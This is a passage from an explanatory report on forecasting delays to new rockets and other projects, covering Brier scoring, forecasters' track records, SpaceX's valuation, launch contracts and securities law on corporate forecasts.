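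The British figures support Kahneman. If planners had lowered their estimates to make room for the markup, large overruns should have returned, but overruns averaged 5%. However, British planners answer to a Treasury that controls the money, and no equivalent body checks rocket schedules. *The Processes of Public Megaproject Cost Estimation* also describes a Danish public project, worth 23.6 billion kroner, that missed its objectives despite using the method. It argues that everyone who helps to produce an estimate adds some bias to it. The method only improves the odds, so one failure can't refute it.

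A launch customer who suspects a builder of gaming its promised date can ignore that date and use the median time from announcement to first flight, which was 93 months for the twelve rockets. For Neutron, that gives December 2028, somewhat later than the corrections based on Rocket Lab's own date. A builder can't shift this forecast by promising a shorter time, but the forecast also leaves out any real information in the promise.

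Park cites the argument that people tend to use up a contingency, such as spare time, if they know it is there. A satellite owner who expects a two-year delay should therefore allow for it in its own plans without telling the builder that the later date is acceptable.

### Scoring forecasts

Checking whether a forecaster was right about one launch says little, so forecasters score many probabilities together. The usual measure is the *Brier score*, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For each event, take the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The score is the average squared difference over *n* events:

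Brier score = (1/*n*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't.

Because the score squares the error, forecasters do best by stating what they believe. If the true chance of a launch is 70%, saying 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Saying 95% to sound decisive gives 0.27, which is worse.

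Suppose two forecasters estimate the chance that each of the twelve rockets will have flown by its first target date, within three years after that date, and within five years after it. The first is a cynic who always says "late" and gives 5% for all three. The second has a rough idea that rockets run a few years late, and gives 10%, 50% and 90%.

| Question | Rockets that had flown | Cynic's score | Second forecaster's score |
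|---|---|---|---|
| By the first target date | 0 of 12 | 0.003 | 0.01 |
| Within three years after it | 5 of 12 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Within five years after it | 12 of 12 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Average | | 0.43 | 0.09 |

The cynic was right about every first date and beat the second forecaster on that question, but overall did much worse than someone who said 50% every time. In all 36 answers, the cynic was 95% sure that the rocket would not have flown, and was right in 19 of them (53%). A customer who relied on these forecasts would never have booked a launch on any of these rockets, including Falcon 9.

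Always expecting failure would score well on newly announced small rockets from start-ups, because about one in ten reaches orbit. A forecaster who always says 5% scores about 0.093, which looks excellent but is slightly worse than the 0.090 from always giving the base rate of 10%. A low score can simply mean that the questions were easy, so it should be compared with the score from the base rate alone.

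### Outsiders' forecasts of launches

Forecasting sites could provide a good test, but their record on new rockets is short. Metaculus users' median forecast for Starship's first orbit was more than four years too early, even though they had no product to sell and could read about every earlier delay.

This is only one question, and a median date can't be turned into a Brier score. Calculating one would require the probabilities users gave for several rockets, such as Vulcan, New Glenn and Ariane 6 as well as Starship. Those probabilities should all come from a fixed time before each deadline, say a year, because a forecast made the day before is nearly always right. Nobody seems to have published such a score.

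A better record comes from Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and former director of MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory. On January 1, 2018, Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robots and AI, and human spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. Most say that something will happen "by" or "no earlier than" a certain year. The spaceflight results come mainly from Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, and a mid-year update, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*.

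| Event | Date Brooks gave in 2018 | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A private company flies test pilots on a suborbital flight | By 2018 | Virgin Galactic did so in December 2018 |
| An American rocket next carries people to orbit | 2019 to 2021 | SpaceX did so in 2020 |
| A second American company does the same | By 2022 | Boeing did so in June 2024 |
| Suborbital tourist flights more than once a week | 2022 to 2026 | Not achieved, and both operators have paused flights |
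| Cargo lands on Mars for a later crew | No earlier than 2026 | Not launched |
| A crew on Mars uses that cargo | No earlier than 2032 | Brooks now doubts that anyone will land before 2040 |

All five of Brooks's "no earlier than" dates for spaceflight that have come due were correct, but a forecaster who wrote "no earlier than 2050" for everything would also have a perfect record. His "by" dates are a harder test. Two of the four were correct, and the other two were too early.

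Many readers thought Brooks very pessimistic in 2018, when SpaceX was promising to land cargo on Mars in 2022 and he doubled the wait to eight years. He now calls that forecast far too optimistic. He made the same kind of error on January 1, 2026, when he thought Blue Origin would probably fly many more suborbital tourists that year because the company usually came close to its stated plans. Later that month, Blue Origin paused the flights for two years to work on its Moon lander.

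Brooks did better on Starship's flight rate. In November 2024 SpaceX's president said that 400 Starship launches within four years would not be a surprise, and Brooks replied that he was quite confident it wouldn't happen by the end of 2028. Starship flew nine times in the first 22 and a half months of those four years.

Brooks's largest miss does not appear in the table. Falcon 9 had flown 46 times when he made his predictions and 582 times eight years later, and he writes that he did not foresee this growth. He had made no forecast about Falcon 9, so the miss did not lower his score. A forecaster's score covers only the questions the forecaster thought to ask, and a sceptic is more likely to ask about promises that sound absurd.

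### Self-driving cars, nuclear plants and data centres

Brooks also keeps a chart of the dates that car industry executives had given by 2017 for self-driving cars. Brooks (2025) reports that companies had missed every date that had come due by January 2025. That is a worse record than the launch industry's, but it depends on a strict definition of self-driving. Waymo, Google's sister company, ran driverless taxis in five major American cities in 2025 and aimed for ten in 2026. Brooks doesn't count them as fully self-driving, because people in a control centre can tell a car what to do when it is stuck.

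This help matters in practice. When a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent so many requests for human confirmation that replies fell behind and cars blocked junctions. A lenient scorer would still say that Waymo delivered driverless taxis several years late, much as some calendars counted Starship's 2023 test as an orbital flight. As in launch, early dates for self-driving cars were too optimistic, and the definition of delivery changed along the way.

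Nuclear plants have slipped by more than rockets. Builders started Olkiluoto 3, a Finnish reactor of a new European design, in 2005 and planned to have it running in 2009. It entered regular service in 2023. Flamanville 3, a French reactor of the same design, took 17 years instead of five. In 2017 the owners of both expected to start them in 2019, according to Locatelli's report. Taking the end of 2019 as the target, the work remaining in September 2017 took about 2.5 times as long as planned in Finland and 3.2 times in France. As with rockets, the new dates were unreliable despite years of extra knowledge.

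New designs don't always run so late. The first reactor of an advanced Japanese type, at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, took about four years from first concrete to commercial service in 1996. Its builders had already put up five reactors of an older type on the same site.

Data centres are the main possible counterexample. xAI, Musk's AI company, built Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 AI chips in Memphis, in 122 days, when the industry norm for a cluster that size was about 24 months. New Space Economy records this as a slip ratio of 0.17, but it compares the build time with that norm, not with a date xAI had promised. The ratio shows that xAI built very fast, but it doesn't measure whether data-centre companies keep their dates. Colossus is also famous because it was exceptional, so treating it as the typical data centre would be like treating Falcon 9 as the typical rocket.

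Launch dates tend to move later, but forecast dates for AI abilities have recently moved earlier. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that all the update's authors now expected AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed the work down. Before the update, even the author with the earliest forecast had given this only an even chance of happening before 2029. Sentinel, another forecasting group, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Nextgov/FCW's *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026). Nobody can score these dates yet, and the forecasters may have moved them too far. But the dates are outsiders' estimates of a whole field, not a builder's promises, so there is no reason to multiply them by a ratio taken from rockets. The self-driving promises, which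 Brooks suggested in January 2025 as a guide to claims about language models, now look like the wrong reference class.

### When the launch record is a fair guide

New Space Economy suggests that Colossus went faster than SpaceX's rockets because xAI bought standard chips and racks, and its crews could install the power, cooling and networks at the same time. xAI also did not have to destroy a series of prototypes to test the design or get an agency's approval for each use. SpaceX's fifth Starship flight was reportedly ready in August 2024 but waited until October for the FAA. Software schedules fall in between. xAI released Grok 3, one of its AI models, only about two months late, but Grok 5, due by the end of 2025, was still unreleased in June 2026.

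Adding the number of repetitions gives four features to compare:

| Technology | New physical hardware | Tests that destroy it | Licence needed | Few repetitions | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New rockets | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Median 1.9 times the promised time |
| The two European reactors | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 3.4 and 4.5 times the planned construction time |
| Driverless taxis | Partly | No | Yes | No | Missed every date due by 2024, on a strict definition |
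| Colossus | No | No | Some | No | A sixth of the industry norm |

The table is evidence against destructive tests as the main cause of delay, since the reactors had none and ran later than the rockets. Repetition isn't enough to prevent delay, because the taxi companies could practise on the road every day and were still late. The builders of all three late technologies had to solve a technical problem nobody had solved before, and then convince a regulator that the result was safe. This may explain the delays, but the hypothesis rests on four cases, one of them the only infrastructure project in New Space Economy's data. The figures in the last column also use different clocks and definitions, so they can't be compared closely.

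A better test would list every large data centre announced since about 2020, including the cancelled ones, with the first opening date promised for each. Chip factories would also be a useful test, because they need new equipment and permits but no destructive flight tests. If the hypothesis is right, data centres that use standard buildings and an existing power supply should open close to their promised dates, and those that need a new power station should open late.

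Until someone collects those figures, the launch record is a reasonable starting point for forecasting new machines that have to work in the physical world and pass a safety review, but a poor one for buildings full of standard parts. SpaceX's planned data centres in orbit belong with the new machines, despite their name. They would use the same kind of chips as Colossus, but in new satellites that depend on Starship flying often. SpaceX has given 2028 only as the earliest year for deploying them. If it had promised them in May 2026 for the end of 2028, applying the twelve rockets' median ratio would give early 2031, and adding their median slip would give early 2032.

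## Using the track record in investments and contracts

Investors can use a forecast of a rocket's delay to decide what to pay for a stake in the company building it, since a late rocket lowers the company's value. Satellite owners can use the forecast to decide which protections to ask for in a launch contract.

### What a delay does to value

Money due later is worth less today, because its owner could have earned a return on it in the meantime. If that return, called the discount rate, is *r* a year, an amount *A* due in *t* years is worth

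*A* / (1 + *r*)^*t*

today. At 10%, $100 due in three years is worth 100 / 1.1³, or about $75. If it takes six years, it is worth about $56. If it also has only a 60% chance of ever arriving, it is worth about $34. The typical rocket among the twelve took nearly twice as long as promised, so the six-year case is close to normal. An investor who believed the three-year date and paid $75 would earn 4.9% a year instead of 10%.

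A company also spends money while it waits. Suppose this one spends $8 a year until the rocket arrives or the six years are up:

| Case | Value of the $100 | Value of the spending | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives after three years | $75 | $20 | $55 |
| Arrives after six years | $56 | $35 | $22 |
| Arrives after six years, with a 60% chance | $34 | $35 | −$1 |

An investment worth $55 on the founder's schedule is worth nothing on a realistic one. Taking six years instead of three reduces its value by $19 through discounting and $15 through extra spending, and the risk that the rocket never arrives removes the rest. If investors could tell after three years which projects would fail, and stopped funding them, the investment would be worth $5, which is a good reason to provide money in stages.

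The extra cash usually comes from selling new shares. If a company with 100 shares has to sell 50 more to pay for a delay, each old share falls from 1% of the company to 0.67%. The extra cost can be large. In 2019 SpaceX expected Starship's development to cost $2 billion to $3 billion, but it has cost about $15 billion, according to *SpaceX Update* (Granda, 2026), a report for the data firm PitchBook.

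Some investors discount a start-up's projected cash flows at 25% or more to cover the risk of failure. This is a reasonable shortcut, but also multiplying those cash flows by a 60% chance of success would count the same risk twice.

The same calculation helps in interpreting share prices. At a 10% discount rate, a one-year delay reduces the present value of a future payment by about 9%. Rocket Lab's shares closed 6.6% down after Neutron's launch moved to 2027. A full year's delay alone would explain that fall only if Neutron made up nearly three-quarters of the company's value, so investors were probably also allowing for extra spending or further delays.

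### Revenue forecasts in SPAC mergers

Several launch companies that went public through SPACs around 2021 gave investors revenue forecasts as well as launch dates. *A Hard Look at SPAC Projections* (Blankespoor, Hendricks and colleagues, 2022) covers two decades of SPAC mergers in all industries. In 80% of them, the company published at least one financial projection, and the average projection reached nearly four years ahead. Companies met only 35% of the revenue forecasts that had come due.

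The online appendix to *A Hard Look at SPAC Projections* shows that companies met 42% of 102 one-year forecasts but only 21% of 39 two-year ones. The second group is small, but chance would rarely produce a gap that wide. Measured against each company's assets, the median one-year error was about zero and the average was a shortfall of 13%, so many companies came close while a few fell far short.

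Most of the longer forecasts were not yet due, so Blankespoor and colleagues compared the promised growth with what other companies had achieved. Firms merging with SPACs projected average revenue growth of 116% a year. Firms recently listed in the ordinary way had achieved 41%, and a matched group of public companies 36%. The average five-year projection would have put a company at the 97th percentile of the newly listed firms, meaning that only about 3% of them had grown faster.

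In the year after the mergers were complete, only 38% of the companies gave any guidance, and it reached about seven months ahead on average. This suggests that the earlier long forecasts had more to do with selling the merger than with how the companies planned.

Three space companies show how widely the results can vary:

| Company | Forecast to investors before the merger | Result |
|---|---|---|
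| Virgin Galactic, suborbital tourism | $590 million of revenue in 2023 (forecast in 2019) | About $7 million |
| Astra | $1.5 billion of revenue in 2025 (forecast in 2021) | Under $10 million in 2022, its last year of launches |
| Rocket Lab | More than $1 billion of revenue in 2026 (forecast in 2021) | $268 million in the third quarter of 2026, a yearly rate of about $1.07 billion |

Virgin Galactic and Astra needed a high flight rate to earn their revenue, and neither came near it. Rocket Lab may fall somewhat short of its revenue forecast for the full year, but it has come close without a single Neutron flight. Its revenue came from Electron and especially from making satellites and their parts, a business it expanded by buying other companies. An investor who correctly expected Neutron to be late would have been wrong to reject the forecast for that reason. Rocket Lab did miss its profit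 target of covering its operating costs by 2023, on a measure that excludes some expenses.

### What SpaceX's share price assumed about Starship

SpaceX went public in June 2026 at $135 a share, which valued the company at about $1.78 trillion. Two valuations published before the listing were much lower. Both estimate the cash the company will produce in each future year, discount it to the present and add it up, as in the example above.

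In *One Small Step for SpaceX, One Giant Leap of Faith for Investors*, Owens, Sharma and colleagues (2026) valued SpaceX at $63 a share for the research firm Morningstar. They used three scenarios that differ in whether SpaceX's planned AI data centres in orbit succeed.

| Scenario | Chance | Value per share | Chance × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No Go": the data centres don't work, and SpaceX gives up around 2028 | 43% | $41 | $17.6 |
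| "MVP": they work, and win about 4% of the computing capacity Morningstar forecasts | 50% | $70 | $35.0 |
| "Moonshot": they win 20% of it by 2040 | 7% | $154 | $10.8 |
| Total | 100% | | $63 |

Rockets and Starlink account for about $40 of the value in every scenario. To reach $135, an investor would have to give the best scenario a 77% chance and the middle one the remaining 23%, according to Morningstar's *Why We Think the SpaceX IPO Is Overvalued*.

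All three scenarios assume that SpaceX will fly Starship 340 times in 2035 and reuse 85% of the hardware. Even "No Go" therefore assumes that Starship succeeds on schedule, and the 43% doesn't account for a late rocket. If Starship flights doubled every 22 months, as Falcon launches did from 2020 to 2025, they would grow from eight a year to 340 a year in late 2036, more than a year later than Morningstar assumes. Morningstar's schedule is far more cautious than Musk's, but it is still optimistic for a worst case.

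Owens and colleagues warn that a meaningful delay to Starship would cut the value substantially, but they don't say by how much. Their figures allow a rough estimate. If the orbital data centres and the spending on them both came three years later, the two successful scenarios would lose a quarter of their AI value at a 10% discount rate, taking about $5 off the $63. Delaying all the profits from rockets and Starlink by three years would take off another $10, but that overstates the loss because Starlink already earns money.

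Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, reached a higher figure. He valued SpaceX at $1.22 trillion in *To Trillion(s) and Beyond*, before the company published its prospectus. After reading the prospectus, he raised his estimate to about $1.3 trillion, or about $100 a share, in *Revisiting the SpaceX Valuation* (2026). Nearly all of the increase came from the cash SpaceX expected to raise.

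Damodaran's model describes each business by its future revenue, profit margin and required investment, so Starship's date enters only through those numbers. For launch, he assumes that SpaceX will have 70% of a $100 billion market in 2036, with a 45% operating margin. At Falcon 9's published price of about $70 million, that $70 billion of revenue would require 1,000 paid launches a year. SpaceX made 43 for customers in 2025. The assumption therefore depends heavily on Starship, or on some new and much larger use for rockets.

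Launch supplies only about a fifth of the operating profit that Damodaran's assumptions imply for 2036, which limits the effect of a delay on this valuation. At his starting discount rate of 8.4%, a three-year delay reduces the present value of profits by 21%. Delaying only the launch profits would take about $4 off the $100. If Starlink's growth were also delayed, because its newest satellites fly on Starship, the loss would be about $14.

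Both estimates leave out the cost of waiting. Another three years of Starship development at the 2025 rate of $3 billion a year would cost SpaceX less than $1 a share, but the same delay could bankrupt a start-up. The $37 gap between Morningstar's and Damodaran's valuations is larger than any of these losses, and much of it comes from how they value AI and Starlink.

### The buyers' case, and the price since

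Investors who paid $135 or more a share had serious arguments. Granda valued SpaceX by comparing it with other listed companies and put launch and Starlink alone at about $1.5 trillion. Morningstar valued the same two businesses at $40 a share, or roughly $0.5 trillion. Owens and colleagues based their forecasts for these businesses partly on research from PitchBook, which Morningstar owns, so the threefold difference comes largely from the valuation method. Comparison with other companies reflects what investors will currently pay for growth, but it also carries over any overpricing of those companies.

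SpaceX also had large new customers for its data centres on the ground, the AI companies Anthropic and Google. Granda estimated that they were renting computing capacity at a rate of about $26 billion a year, although either side could end the contracts with 90 days' notice. The investment bank Goldman Sachs forecast that SpaceX's 2030 revenue would include $322 billion from AI and $144 billion from Starlink, but only $8.3 billion from rockets, according to Stocktwits' *SpaceX's AI Revenue Could Eclipse Starlink*. Goldman had a reason to be optimistic because it was a lead underwriter, one of the banks selling the shares.

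On those numbers, rocket sales would supply less than 2% of SpaceX's revenue. Cambridge Judge Business School's *SpaceX's $1.8 trillion IPO* (2026) describes a research paper that reached a similar view, treating the price as a bet on what cheap launch makes possible rather than on launch itself. Buyers could also accept that Musk's dates were wrong. Caleb Henry of the research firm Quilty Space told Scientific American (*SpaceX's targeted $1.75-trillion valuation rests on engineering that hasn't happened yet*) that Musk could miss a goal by half and still be ahead of everyone else.

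That argument supports owning the company only if the price is low enough. In Damodaran's simulations before the prospectus, $1.75 trillion was within the range of plausible values, but an investor who paid that much could expect little or no gain.

| Date in 2026 | SpaceX share price |
|---|---|
| Listing, June 12 | $135 |
| Close of the second day of trading | $192.50 |
| Peak | Above $225 |
| July 15 | $134 |
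| October 28 | $145.23 |
| November 27 | $127.44 |

The peak comes from Brown's *SpaceX shares priced at $135 in June's record-breaking IPO, spiked above $225* (2026), the July price from The Straits Times' *SpaceX shares slide below IPO price* (2026), and the last two from EconoTimes' *SpaceX Class A Shares Decline 12.25% Over 30 Days to Nov. 27* (2026). By late November, a buyer at the listing price had lost about 6%, and a buyer at the peak at least 43%.

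Early prices were a poor guide because investors could trade only about 4% of the shares. Existing owners had agreed not to sell at first, and Musk can't sell his until June 2027. The price also didn't follow Starship's progress. The shares fell 12% in the 30 days to November 27, even though SpaceX caught a Starship returning from orbit on November 14. Third-quarter revenue rose 161% to $14.6 billion, but capital spending exceeded it by $5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Spending Tops Revenue by $5 Billion* (2026).

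This doesn't show which valuation of the company was correct. At $127, the shares still cost twice Morningstar's estimate, and most of the cash forecast in both models would come in the 2030s.

### SpaceX's forecasts and what came of them

Granda also kept a record of 51 SpaceX commitments, of which 41 had a definite outcome by June 2026. SpaceX had eventually met 66% of those 41 but only 17% on time, and the late ones were 2.2 years late on average. Granda therefore advises adding about two years to any date SpaceX gives.

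A two-year allowance for every goal would be too short for a new rocket and too long for a production goal, because average delays differ by category. New launch vehicles came 39 months late on average, which is also the median slip of the twelve rockets. Crewed spaceflight goals came 24 months late, Starlink goals 11 and production goals 8.

The rule also failed an early test. Granda's adjustment moved the date of Starship's first commercial payload to 2027 or 2028, but SpaceX delivered one in September 2026, if its own Starlink satellites count as commercial. Adding two years was far too much when the deadline was only months away and the rocket was already flying.

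Some of SpaceX's private forecasts have since become public. They are valuable because the company had less reason to impress anyone with them, though investors saw some of them.

| Forecast | Result |
|---|---|
| Made in 2015: Starlink earns almost $12 billion in 2022 | $1.4 billion |
| Early plan: Starlink earns more than $30 billion in 2025, with over 40 million subscribers | $11.4 billion, and 10.3 million subscribers in early 2026 |
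| Made in 2021: Starlink's yearly revenue first passes $10 billion in 2026 | Passed in 2025 |
| Made in 2023: Starship starts launching Starlink satellites in 2024 | September 2026 |

Reuters' *SpaceX's Starlink falls short of growth expectations despite revenue surge* (2023) reported the 2015 forecast, which the Wall Street Journal had found in company documents. The second is from the Benton Institute's *Exclusive Peek at SpaceX Data Shows Loss in 2015*. The last two come from documents made public in a Delaware court case, as the satellite consultant Tim Farrar describes in *The problem with Starship* (2026). Most of the numbers were blacked out, so Farrar worked out the 2021 forecast partly from the number of characters under each black mark, which makes it less certain than the others.

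SpaceX made the first two forecasts when Starlink had neither a factory nor a full team of engineers. By 2021 it had satellites in orbit and paying customers, and its forecast of Starlink's revenue turned out slightly too low. Its Falcon launch targets improved in the same way, becoming reliable only once Falcon 9 was flying often.

Starship came about two years late against the 2023 forecast, but Starlink's revenue didn't suffer much because Falcon 9 kept launching the satellites. SpaceX had expected to stop using Falcon 9 for this in 2026. An investor should ask whether a business can run on an older rocket while it waits for the new one. Starlink could, and Rocket Lab's satellite business didn't need Neutron. But SpaceX itself regards data centres in orbit as attractive at scale only with a fully reusable Starship.

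Forecasts that circulate while a company is selling shares deserve more doubt. According to TMF Associates (2026), Farrar's firm, SpaceX's expected revenue for 2023 rose from about $8 billion in July of that year to $9 billion in November, with $15 billion forecast for 2024. Actual revenue was $7.4 billion in 2023 and roughly $11 billion in 2024. The November estimate for 2023 was more than 20% too high, with less than two months of the year left.

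### Contracts that allow for delay

Customers, who can't discount a late launch as investors do, can write contracts that cost less when the rocket is late. NASA's commercial cargo programme shows how the main tools work. The agency needed someone to supply the International Space Station after the Shuttle retired, so in August 2006 it agreed to pay SpaceX up to $278 million and Rocketplane Kistler, the successor to the bankrupt Kistler Aerospace, up to $207 million to develop cargo vehicles.

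Paying only for completed milestones limits how much a buyer loses if a company fails. NASA paid a fixed sum each time a company completed an agreed step, such as a design review, an engine test or a demonstration flight. One of Rocketplane Kistler's steps was to raise private money. It couldn't, so NASA ended the agreement in October 2007 after paying about $32 million. If NASA had paid in advance, it could have lost the whole $207 million.

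Milestone payments limited NASA's loss but didn't keep SpaceX on time. The company was supposed to complete its last demonstration by September 2009, but its capsule didn't reach the space station until May 2012. The work took 69 months instead of 37, a slip ratio of 1.9. NASA added $118 million for extra tests and milestones, because a company that runs short of cash can't finish the work that earns its next payment.

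Which milestones a contract uses matters as much as how many it has. A builder can pass design reviews and sign up investors without showing that its rocket works, so a customer should hold back most of the money until hardware has passed a test. The customer should also define beforehand what counts as passing each test, just as a forecaster defines what counts as keeping a promise.

**Fixed prices.** A fixed price suits a customer whose requirements won't change and a builder that can afford a loss, because the builder pays for its own overruns. Boeing has lost more than $2 billion on its fixed-price contract for the Starliner crew capsule and stayed in business. A start-up with the same loss would probably go bankrupt, leaving the customer without a launch.

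A customer with few alternatives may also pay more than the fixed price. NASA's inspector general reported in 2019 that the agency had agreed to pay Boeing $287 million above the contract's prices, partly to avoid a gap in flights to the International Space Station.

NASA replaced Rocketplane Kistler with Orbital Sciences in 2008, so it again had two suppliers. Orbital's Antares exploded in October 2014, and SpaceX's Falcon 9 broke up eight months later, in June 2015. Orbital resumed deliveries that December by launching its capsule on an Atlas V, a rocket from a third company. A second supplier protects a customer only if the same fault can't stop both rockets, as Amazon found when it booked Vulcan and New Glenn.

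A satellite owner can use the forecast to estimate what a backup launch is worth. Neutron has about a 16% chance of not having flown by the end of 2028. If the satellite would earn $50 million a year, and a backup would save a year's wait if Neutron hasn't flown by then, reserving the backup is worth up to 0.16 × $50 million, or $8 million.

The right to leave a launch contract helps a customer only if another rocket can take the satellite. Viasat and Inmarsat, two satellite operators, had each planned to launch a satellite on Falcon Heavy. As the rocket slipped, both moved their satellites to Europe's Ariane 5, which had room and could carry them. Ariane 5 launched them in June 2017, eight months before Falcon Heavy first flew. In 2026, most rockets are booked or grounded, so a customer who leaves may not find another launch.

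A right to cancel that begins only when the launch date passes comes too late for a customer who has to book a replacement launch two years ahead. Tying the right to an earlier event is better. For example, a Neutron customer could ask for the right to cancel and get its deposit back if the first stage hasn't passed its pressure test by an agreed date.

Customers can also demand a penalty for lateness, but in the earlier example of a $100 million contract, being late would have to cost the founder more than about $81 million before giving an honest date became more profitable. Few builders would sign such a clause, and those that did would raise the price to cover it. A customer is therefore better off working from its own forecast. Before signing, it also has more bargaining power with a company that needs its first customers than with one whose schedule is full.

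### When a wrong forecast breaks the law

Investors have no contract for a launch date, so they depend on securities law. In the United States that law punishes false or misleading statements, not failed predictions. The distinction is easier to see from examples:

| A rocket company tells investors | Usual legal position |
|---|---|
| It will transform humanity's future in space | Too vague to be false |
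| It expects to launch in 2028, and believes this | Lawful, even if it launches in 2032 |
| It expects to launch in 2028, but its own schedule shows 2030 | Possibly fraud, if someone can prove it |
| Its engine has passed a test that the engine failed | A false statement of fact |

Courts call the first kind of statement *puffery*, meaning praise or optimism so general that no reasonable investor would rely on it. In 2024 a federal judge dismissed a lawsuit by investors in the cryptocurrency Dogecoin, treating Musk's remarks about it, including the idea of SpaceX taking it to the Moon, as aspiration and puffery. A dated forecast is more specific, so a company can't rely on this defence as easily.

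The second and third statements use the same words and differ only in whether the speaker believes them. In a 2015 case about the pharmacy company Omnicare, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't false merely because it proves wrong. A stated opinion can still mislead if the speaker doesn't hold it or leaves out important facts about its basis. An internal schedule can be important evidence in a lawsuit because it can show what the speaker believed and knew.

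The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gives companies extra protection for *forward-looking statements*, such as plans and revenue projections. Under this *safe harbour*, investors generally can't win damages over a forecast if the company labelled it as one and gave meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. They also lose if they can't prove the speaker actually knew it was false. A standard list of risks may not be enough, particularly if the company warns that something might happen when it already has.

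The safe harbour doesn't cover statements of present or past fact. It applies only to private lawsuits, so the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, can still take action. It also excludes a company's first sale of shares to the public. This exclusion helps explain why companies that list in the ordinary way concentrate on current results and near-term plans, as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Pros and Cons of IPOs and SPAC Mergers* (2026) describes.

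The safe harbour did not cover SpaceX's prospectus. Damodaran counted $28 trillion of potential markets in it and thought that estimate bordered on fantasy, but SpaceX also cautioned investors there against relying unduly on estimates of market size. Once a company is public, the safe harbour covers its later forecasts if it gives the right warnings. Musk's August 2026 forecast of daily Starship flights could therefore have more legal protection than the dates in the prospectus, which is another reason to give the prospectus more weight.

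Many lawyers used to think that the safe harbour covered SPAC mergers, because the SPAC was already listed. In January 2024 the SEC adopted rules that bar SPACs from using the safe harbour and make the private company share legal responsibility for the merger documents. Those documents must explain the main assumptions behind any projections and state whether the company's board still believes them. Companies can still publish a five-year forecast, but at greater risk. The 35% that Blankespoor and colleagues found comes from mergers before the change, so it may be too low for newer forecasts.

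The SEC's case against Momentus, which was developing a space tug to move satellites between orbits, shows the difference between optimism and a false statement. Momentus agreed in 2020 to merge with a SPAC called Stable Road. In July 2021 the SEC charged both companies, Stable Road's chief executive and Momentus's founder, Mikhail Kokorich. The SEC said Momentus had told investors that it had successfully tested its engine in space, when its only test there had failed to meet its main goals. It also alleged that the company had misled investors about national security concerns over Kokorich, which threatened the licences Momentus needed to fly.

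Stable Road repeated the claim about the engine without checking it properly. The two companies and Stable Road's chief executive agreed to pay more than $8 million in penalties to settle, without admitting or denying the findings, while Kokorich contested the case.

Momentus had also given investors very ambitious revenue forecasts, but missing those would probably not have been enough to bring a case. The claim about the test was different because it described a past event whose results the company had. Before investing, outsiders can check such a claim by asking for the test data, the date and the conditions that counted as a pass. A company that has passed should have little trouble providing them.
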